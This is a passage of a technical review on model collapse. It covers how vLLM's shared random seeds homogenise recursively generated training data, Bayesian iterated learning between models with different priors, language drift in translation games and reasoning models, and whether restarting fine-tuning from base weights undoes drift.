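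To choose the next token, vLLM draws a positive random number q for every token in the vocabulary, from an exponential distribution with mean 1. It then selects the token with the largest value of p/q, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. Over many draws, this selects each token with exactly its probability p. But a token that happens to get a small q has a much better chance at that step. Given its draw, vLLM selects it with probability

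exp(−q(1 − p)/p).

If p is 5% and q is 0.05, the chance is 39%. A draw of q this low comes up about one time in 20. If q is 1, the chance is practically zero. Averaged over all possible draws of q, the chance is 5%.

The trouble develops in three steps:

1. With one seed for the whole batch, every text gets the same draws at the same position. A token with a favourable draw appears there in about 39% of the texts instead of 5%, even if their subjects are unrelated.
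2. Fine-tuning on these texts makes the token more probable at that position.
3. The next generation reuses the seed, so the same token gets the same favourable draw and now starts from a higher probability.

In Liu and Han's simplified model of this feedback, each round of training moves a token's probability part of the way towards the share of texts that contain it. If it moves halfway each time, the probability of the token in the example rises from 5% to 22%, 53% and then 74% over three generations. With separate draws for each text, it would stay near 5%.

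The texts sampled from the original model are not independent of one another. Inspecting any one of them would not reveal this fault, because each is a valid random sample on its own.

In one experiment, the phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts before any training, then in 16, 577 and finally all 800. No prompt contained the phrase, and it did not appear in the starting model's texts when each text was generated with its own seed.

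### Four ways to set the seed

Liu and Han separated the effect of sharing a seed within a batch from the effect of reusing the same seed in every generation. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 short openings from Wikipedia paragraphs. A filter removed very short or repetitive texts, and Liu and Han then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 2,100 of the remaining texts.

Diversity here is the number of different four-word sequences divided by the total number of four-word sequences, measured on 800 texts. The table gives this ratio before training and after three generations for two models, one with 1.6 billion parameters and one with 3 billion.

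| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One for the batch, reused every generation | 0.98 → 0.15 | 0.98 → 0.05 |
| One for the batch, new every generation | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| One per text, reused every generation | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| One per text, new every generation | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

The rapid loss occurred only when the texts shared a seed and the next generation reused it. Researchers can therefore avoid this loss and keep an experiment repeatable by giving each text its own fixed seed.

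The researchers tested eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. Reusing a shared seed lowered the ratio to between 0.05 and 0.38 in seven of them and hardly changed it in the eighth. With separate seeds, the ratio was 0.98 or above in all eight after three generations. The researchers ran most settings only once, but repeat runs with the same seed differed by no more than 0.017, which is far smaller than the difference between shared and separate seeds in the seven affected models.

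Using a new shared seed in each generation slows the process but does not remove the risk. In three models followed for eight generations under this rule, one phrase spread to 15% of one model's texts, and another jumped to 30% of a second model's. The draws no longer favour the same phrase every time, but some phrases still enter many texts at once in each generation.

The damage also remains in the model after the seeds change. After three generations of StableLM-2-1.6B with the reused seed, Liu and Han gave each new text its own seed. The ratio recovered only to 0.82, and 46% of the new texts still contained the phrase that had appeared in every earlier text.

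At a temperature of 0.7, the two models tested lost diversity slowly over six generations, at about the same rate whether or not the seed was reused. A lower temperature may leave fewer moderately likely tokens for a favourable draw to promote.

### Different models can get the same draws

Using two different models does not prevent this problem. vLLM's draws depend on the seed, the position in the text and the token's index in the vocabulary, but not on the model. Liu and Han reconstructed the draws for vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and found that the first 32,000 tokens always got the same draws.

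Two models that share a seed are more likely to write the same word at the same position if their vocabularies give that word the same number. At one position, a shared seed made StableLM-2-1.6B write "in" in 262 of 800 texts, when about 5 were expected. SmolLM3-3B and OLMo-2-1B, which come from other developers, use the same number for "in" and wrote it at that position in 281 and 268 texts. StableLM-3B, from the same developer as StableLM-2-1.6B, uses a different number for "in" and wrote it there only once.

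Two peers with matching vocabularies could therefore adopt the same odd phrases without learning anything from each other. After separate training with the reused seed, two Qwen models both wrote about a "car wash" in most of their texts, though not in the same generation. With separate seeds, neither used the phrase. In an experiment on peers, such shared phrases could easily be mistaken for homogenisation. If the peers also trained on each other's texts, each one's output would reinforce the phrases the other already used often.

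The researchers tested two groups of three models that pooled their texts and trained on the pool for three generations. The table gives the pool's ratio of distinct four-word sequences.

| Group | Reused shared seed | Separate seeds |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B, StableLM-2-1.6B and StableLM-3B | 0.98 → 0.45 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-2 | 0.97 → 0.82 | 0.99 → 1.00 |

With the reused seed, the most vulnerable models did somewhat better in a group than alone. Qwen3-1.7B finished at 0.63 in its group but at 0.27 when it trained only on its own output. Phi-2, which was more resistant, finished at 0.87 in its group and 0.92 alone. Someone who didn't know about the seed might conclude that training with peers prevented collapse in Qwen3-1.7B and caused it in Phi-2.

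The fault can also spread to texts it did not originally affect. When 30% of StableLM-3B's texts shared the reused seed, the ratio among those texts fell to 0.37 by the third generation, while the ratio among the others was still 0.98. Two generations later, the ratio among the others had fallen to 0.83. By then the repeated phrases were common enough in the training set for the model to learn them in the ordinary way. A model with badly set seeds could probably affect a correctly sampled peer in the same way, but the researchers did not test this.

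### What remains with separate seeds

Separate seeds prevented the rapid repetition, but the models still changed. In five of the eight, the texts got longer and their perplexity, measured with a separate GPT-2 model, rose slowly. After three generations, it was between a third higher and about twice as high. StableLM-2-1.6B drifted by a similar amount whether each generation started from the original model or from the previous one.

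The other three models became incoherent. Granite-3.3-2B produced jumbled words in the second generation and strings of brackets and punctuation in the third, when 93% of its texts contained a long run of symbols. Two Qwen models began writing lists of words and switching languages. After three generations, all three scored 0.98 or higher for diversity, because nonsense can consist almost entirely of new word sequences.

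In the group with Qwen3-1.7B and Phi-2, the average content of the texts also moved about as far with separate seeds as with the reused seed. Correct sampling therefore removes one cause of collapse but does not make a closed loop stable. Liu and Han did not establish why some models drifted and others broke down. They used one training recipe and only Wikipedia prompts, so another recipe might change which models fail.

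### Which earlier experiments the fault could affect

The fault cannot explain Hodel and West's main results, because they used beam search, which makes no random draws. They took this method from Shumailov and colleagues, so the fault can't explain the lists of jackrabbits either. The temperature experiments did use random sampling, but Hodel and West ran their models with Hugging Face's Transformers library, whose standard generator draws independently for each text in a batch.

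Kazdan and colleagues' comparison of ways to keep old data is more vulnerable to this sampling fault. For experiments with Google's Gemma-2-27B model, their script sent vLLM 64 identical empty prompts at a time, asked for 64 texts from each and gave all the prompts the same seed. When Liu and Han ran the same kind of request with a smaller model, they got only 64 different texts instead of up to 4,096. Kazdan and colleagues' script also restarted its sequence of seeds in every run.

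The data that Kazdan and colleagues released show a similar pattern. One set of 12,531 texts contains only 907 different ones, and about three quarters of its rows are texts that appear 54 to 60 times each. If every text in a training set appears 64 times, the set has only 1/64 as many independent examples as rows, so chance alone would remove variety 64 times as fast. Liu and Han did not rerun the training with separate seeds, so the effect on the published results is unknown. Neither the mathematical results for bell curves nor the separate evidence that accumulating data limits error depends on this software.

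Vu and colleagues set the random seed for each generation of fine-tuning from the generation's number. If the same seed also controlled text sampling, it changed every generation, which would rule out the worst form of the fault. But their three models were copies of OPT-350m with the same vocabulary, so if the software shared random draws between models, all three could have received the same draws within a generation. That might have made their outputs more alike, though it would not easily explain why the science models improved on held-out mathematics answers written by people.

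Matsui and colleagues sampled captions at random, so the sampling fault could in principle have affected their game, depending on the software and seeds. However, their main results do not look like its effects. Replayed draws would tend to insert the same words at the same positions in captions of unrelated pictures, but the unfiltered models took on each other's style and vocabulary. Knowledge distillation, which used no sampled captions, produced similar forgetting.

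A simple check is to generate texts before any training, once with the planned seeds and once with a separate seed for each text. In five models, Liu and Han found that 6% to 9% of texts shared their first three words with another text when the batch had one seed, compared with at most 0.3% with separate seeds. Captions often begin with "a man" or "a group of" with either setting, so for captioners the difference between the two settings matters more than the percentage in either one.

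Seeds can distort the testing of models as well as their training. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had language models answer the same multiple-choice questions many times. In 12 runs with a separate seed for each answer, Ali detected no tendency for particular questions to be answered right or wrong together. When all the questions in one pass shared a seed, a strong tendency appeared, mostly because the random draws favoured the same answer letter on many questions at once.

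Such a pattern could look like a gap in the model's knowledge. If two peers with matching vocabularies were tested with the same seed, their mistakes could also overlap more often than their training would explain. The safeguard in both training and testing is to calculate each seed from the run, generation, model and prompt, so that the experiment is repeatable but no two texts use the same random draws.

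## Iterated learning from a model pretrained on human text

Even when sampling works correctly, a loop of models can drift because learners pick up some patterns more easily than others. Linguists studied this effect in human language long before model collapse became a concern. In iterated learning, each learner infers a language from a limited sample of the previous learner's speech, then produces the sample for the next learner. The limited sample, called a bottleneck, favours regular patterns. Someone who has never heard the past tense of "wring" can still form "wringed" from the general rule, but the irregular "wrung" survives only if the learner hears it.

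### How a chain forgets its first speaker

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up. They assumed that all learners share a prior P(h), the probability they give to each possible language h before hearing any speech. A speaker of language h produces a sample d with probability P(d | h). The learner applies Bayes' rule,

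P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d),

where P(d) is the probability of the sample averaged over all languages, weighted by the prior. The learner then picks a language at random according to these posterior probabilities.

Suppose the speaker's language already follows the prior, so that each language h has probability P(h). The sample d then has probability P(d), and the learner ends up with language h with probability

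Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h),

where the sums run over all possible samples. P(d) cancels in the first step, and the probabilities of everything a speaker of h could say add up to 1 in the second. The learner's language therefore follows the prior too, and so does the next learner's.

A chain that starts away from the prior still converges to it under the same mild conditions as Metropolis-Hastings sampling. Griffiths and Kalish explain that the first speaker's data is only one piece of information, whereas the prior affects every handover. In the long run, the original data has no influence. A larger sample slows convergence but doesn't change the result.

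The prior covers everything that makes one language easier to learn than another, including earlier data from other sources, so it need not be innate. For a language model, it would include the human text from pretraining. If fine-tuning worked like Bayesian learning, converging to such a prior might be fairly harmless.

### Two models with different priors

The proof requires a shared prior, which two separately trained models are unlikely to have. Suppose model A favours the word "sofa" over "couch" with a prior of 0.9, while model B has a prior of 0.5. They take turns, and each learns from one word spoken by the other. That word matches the speaker's current preference 80% of the time. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that the listener will prefer "sofa":

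| Listener | Before hearing a word | After "sofa" | After "couch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 97% | 69% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 20% |

If B prefers "sofa", A hears that word 80% of the time and ends up preferring it with probability 0.8 × 0.973 + 0.2 × 0.692, or 0.917. If B prefers "couch", the result is 0.748. The same calculation for B gives 0.68 and 0.32. Let a and b be the long-run probabilities that A and B prefer "sofa". Then

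a = 0.917b + 0.748(1 − b)
b = 0.68a + 0.32(1 − a).

The solution is a = 0.85 and b = 0.63. The starting point hardly matters, since each round reduces its influence to about 6% of what it was. If B starts out certain to prefer "couch" and speaks first, then after the first round A prefers "sofa" 75% of the time and B prefers it 59% of the time. After the second round, the figures are already 85% and 63%.

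A's preference moved 5 points from its prior and B's moved 13, so A, the model with the stronger bias, had more influence. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues found the same in *When extremists win* (2017), which simulated people learning a grammatical rule from ten sentences. Half the learners had a weak expectation that the rule would apply 67% of the time, and the other half had a strong expectation of 9%. The average expectation was 38%, but the mixed chain settled at 27%. Learners with weak expectations used the rule 36% of the time, and those with strong expectations used it 17.5% of the time.

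In another simulation, each juror saw the previous juror's vote. Some jurors ignored it and had a 40% chance of voting for the plaintiff, while the others trusted it heavily and had a prior of 60%. An equal mix of the two settled at 43% for the plaintiff, close to the 40% of the jurors who ignored the vote, who behave like a frozen model. A chain of only trusting jurors rose from 60% to 67% because they treated earlier votes as new evidence, although everyone had seen the same trial.

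Larger samples make A and B more alike but don't bring back the original language. If they exchanged ten words per turn instead of one, in the long run A would prefer "sofa" about 75% of the time and B about 74%. These preferences would be close to those with one word per turn, but the starting point would lose its influence more slowly, by about 12% per round.

How a learner chooses from its posterior matters more. In the journal version of their study, Navarro and colleagues note that learners who always pick the most probable language exaggerate the prior, especially when they have little data. Under this rule, model A would always prefer "sofa", because it still assigns that word a 69% probability after receiving "couch". Model B would copy whichever word it received and prefer "sofa" 80% of the time.

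Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, showed that groups whose members pool their speech need not converge to the prior, even when all members share it, because each learner assumes that all the data came from one speaker. The difference can be small. For example, two copies of model A that each heard both copies' words would settle at 91% instead of 90%.

### Two translators that stop using ordinary English

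Rewarding models for success at a task can also pull them away from human language. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) studies this in a translation game. A sender translates a French sentence into English, and a receiver translates the English into German. Both earn a reward when the German matches a human translation, but nothing rewards good English. As a result, the models turn English into a private code, which is called language drift.

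The translators were small recurrent networks, a type of model that transformers have since largely replaced. They first learned from human translations of recorded talks, then played the game with image captions. After training for the task alone, the sender repeated words and full stops and combined word fragments into nonsense such as "acacgame". The receiver's German still improved greatly.

Seeded Iterated Learning interrupts this process. It starts with a pretrained sender and receiver, which are the first students, and repeats these steps:

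1. Copy both students to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the game, for 4,000 steps in the translation experiment.
3. Have the teacher sender translate French sentences, and train the student sender to imitate its English for 200 steps.
4. Freeze the student sender and train the student receiver on the game for 300 steps, so that it adapts to the new English.
5. Discard the teachers and use the students for the next cycle.

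The first students start from the pretrained weights, and each later student continues from the previous student's weights. No student inherits a teacher's weights, so what the sender learned in those 4,000 steps reaches its student only through a short period of imitation. As measured by a separate language model, the students usually produced more regular English than their teachers.

Lu and colleagues also tried resetting the students to the pretrained model in every cycle, but progress on the task soon stopped.

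The table shows each method's results, averaged over five runs. The first two columns give BLEU scores for the German and the intermediate English. The last column shows how often another model could use the English caption to pick the right image out of 20, where guessing would give 5%. In the rows with human text, the models also keep training on their original translations at the given weight, much like replay.

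| Method | German | English | Right image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models | 15.7 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
| Sender frozen | 22.0 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
| Task reward only | 27.1 | 14.5 | 9.7% |
| Task reward and human text, weight 0.1 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 13.6% |
| Task reward and human text, weight 1 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 23.7% |
| Task reward and human text, weight 5 | 24.6 | 30.8 | 23.5% |
| Seeded Iterated Learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 21.7% |

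Seeded Iterated Learning had the best German score and kept the English score at its original level. Training on human text with a weight of 1 scored about one BLEU point lower in German and slightly better on both measures of English, but it required keeping the original data. The game still used human German translations as a check, so this was not a closed loop.

The method had to keep running to prevent drift. When the researchers stopped the cycles and continued with task training alone, the English score immediately began to fall.

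A simpler game with invented words gave some evidence that the bottleneck matters. Training a student for longer on its teacher's chosen messages did little harm. But when the student copied the teacher's full probabilities for every word, longer training lowered the language score, presumably because it passed on more of the teacher's drift.

### Adding human text to the teacher

*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same team, examined the different weaknesses of the two safeguards. When the team ran the translation game for longer, combining task reward with human text worked well at first, but the English deteriorated suddenly after about 150,000 steps. At the same point, the reward and the human text began to push the sender's weights in opposite directions. This is consistent with a conflict between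 the two goals causing the collapse, but doesn't prove it. Giving human text more weight delayed the collapse but lowered the German score.

Seeded Iterated Learning did not collapse in this way, but its sender gave human translations a much lower probability than a sender that kept training on human text did. The Seeded Iterated Learning sender wrote regular English that differed slightly from what people write.

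The supervised variant adds human text to the teacher's training and leaves the student's training unchanged. The teacher minimises

task loss + α × loss on human translations,

with α set to 0.5 in the best version. The student imitates only the teacher's output. This variant avoided the late collapse and achieved the best English BLEU at about the same German score. It also modelled human translations better than the original method, but still not as well as direct training on them.

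Mixing human text into the student's data instead was unstable, and even the best mix performed worse, so mixing ratios that work in other loops may not work here. The researchers suggest that combining two styles of English makes it harder for the student to learn a regular language, but they did not test this directly.

### Language drift in reasoning models

Modern language models are much larger, but they can also drift when training rewards only the result. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before answering and receive a reward if a program finds the final answer correct. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A penalty for mixing languages made the text easier to read but lowered performance.

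Sullivan and Koller measure drift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence from human text to the model's output, which grows as the model assigns less probability to what people would write. They prove that rewarding answers alone allows unlimited drift, because a model can change its wording and still answer correctly. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset limits drift, because the model must keep assigning enough probability to the texts in that dataset. But in iterated learning the dataset changes with every generation and the limit can move with it, so the theorem does not rule out steady drift.

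They also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. In practice, the loss may be small. The theorem doesn't establish how much drift is needed for a useful level of reward, and all of the drift it describes can come from the model giving more confident answers while its reasoning stays the same. In the translation game, Seeded Iterated Learning scored higher on the task than unrestricted training, even though it preserved the English.

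In their experiments, reward training caused more drift than supervised training when a task required behaviour the base model lacked. Separate runs from the same model on the same data also developed different wording. Two models trained from the same base could therefore become less able to interpret each other's outputs.

### Ten generations from the same base model

A chain of language models can follow the original form of iterated learning more closely if every learner starts with the same weights. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, did this with the pretrained models LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They began with 50,000 passages from a large text collection. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 new passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. They ran each condition five times.

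They compared three ways of selecting the training text: keeping all of it, keeping a random 70%, and keeping the 70% that the larger LLaMA-2-13B scored highest. That model scored passages on whether it could answer questions about them, whether their statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved their meaning.

The main measure was systematicity, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" are a systematic pair. A second test, COGS, requires a model to interpret new combinations of familiar words and structures. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2.

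| Measure | At the start | No filter | Random filter | Quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| COGS accuracy | 34% | 21% | 23% | 41% |
| Regular verb forms | 62% | 87% | 86% | 71% |

Without a filter, systematicity rose to 0.47 in the third generation, then fell. Guo and colleagues had predicted this from iterated learning theory. Learning from limited data favours regular structure, but if nothing rewards clear communication, the language eventually becomes too simple to express distinctions. The quality filter added some pressure to communicate clearly. The random filter made almost no difference, just as random rejection had failed in the captioners' game with invented messages.

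To check whether the early rise came only from tidying up irregular human text, the researchers repeated the experiment with passages from an artificial, fully regular grammar. Systematicity still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33. Tidying up could account for much of the larger rise with human text. The later decline is stronger evidence because it appeared with both kinds of starting text and in both models.

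Without a filter, LLaMA-2's vocabulary halved over the chain, from 28,412 words to 14,209, while with the quality filter it fell to 22,847. The rarest quarter of grammatical constructions retained 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions and quotations with inverted word order disappeared early, but simple statements survived.

Irregular verb forms declined by 43%. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, and by the tenth the models sometimes wrote "goed" and "swimmed". The quality filter limited the decline to 15%.

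Separate runs produced very similar results after ten generations, even with different starting text. This fits a process that gradually forgets its original data. But the proof by Griffiths and Kalish would predict a milder outcome. If fine-tuning sampled from a posterior, with the base model as the prior, the chain should converge to the kind of text the base model normally writes, and a model pretrained on human text is unlikely to write "goed" very often.

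One probable reason for the difference is that the researchers sampled text at a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely tokens, which gives common forms an extra advantage in every generation. Regular verb forms reached 81% at a temperature of 1 and 92% at 0.5. Fine-tuning also may not behave like Bayesian learning. Guo and colleagues describe the link to the theory as a structural similarity, not a mathematical equivalence.

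### What a restart can undo

In this experiment, each new model started with undamaged weights, so the text alone must have carried the damage from one generation to the next. Guo and colleagues did not run the same chain with each model starting from the previous model's weights, which would have shown how much the restarts reduced the damage.

A simple calculation shows when a restart should help. Let a model's position be its distance from the original model's style, and suppose generation adds a fixed bias of 1 unit to the text. Each training run then moves the model a fraction λ of the way from its starting weights to that text. If every run restarts from the original model, the position after generation t is

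xₜ = λ(xₜ₋₁ + 1),

which settles at λ/(1 − λ). If training continues from the previous weights, the position increases by λ every time and never settles.

With light training (λ = 0.5), the restarted model levels off 1 unit from its starting point, while the continued model is 5 units away after ten generations and still moving. With thorough training (λ = 0.9), the restarted model is 5.9 units away after ten generations and the continued model is 9 units away. The restarted model eventually also reaches 9. A restart therefore pulls the model back towards its starting point, as mixing in original data does, but more thorough training on the new text weakens this effect.

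*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) compared restarted and continued training. The researchers gave language models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then repeatedly trained them on their own responses. One method was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one set of responses over another. The researchers used the latest model's responses as the favoured set and the original model's as the other. The trait often grew stronger with each cycle, in some runs to an extreme, when training continued from the latest weights. It mostly stayed the same or faded when each cycle restarted from the original model.

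The comparison changes both the starting weights and the reference model. This training method penalises a model for moving away from the reference, which here was the model that started each cycle, so continuing from the latest weights also moved the reference. Keeping the original reference might have limited the growth even without restarting the weights.

Traits seldom grew with restarts and ordinary supervised training, but they often survived. A mystical tone persisted for at least 20 cycles when there were enough examples. Of 270 runs that trained models on generated documents, only 12 showed a trait growing by at least 15 points out of 100, the researchers' threshold. Most of the growth under supervised training came with a loss of coherence, and one model ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

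Restarting may make little difference in ordinary fine-tuning, because the text can preserve most of what the weights would have kept. Liu and Han's experiment on random seeds also suggests this, since the model they tested drifted by a similar amount with and without restarts.

Restarting both captioners from their own pretrained weights before every turn would remove any forgetting that had built up in the weights over earlier turns. The models' original biases would also continue to influence their captions, as in the "sofa" example, where both priors stay fixed. But a model could still lose a word such as "frisbee" within a single turn if its partner's captions never contained it and training was thorough enough. A restarted model would also keep what it had learned from its partner only if the next batch of captions taught it again.

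Restarting from the pretrained weights can therefore undo damage only if the training text is also free of it. If a developer finds a fault in the fifth round and restarts, but trains on captions from that round, the model will learn the same fault again. The captions have to come from before the fault appeared, or from a source it didn't affect.
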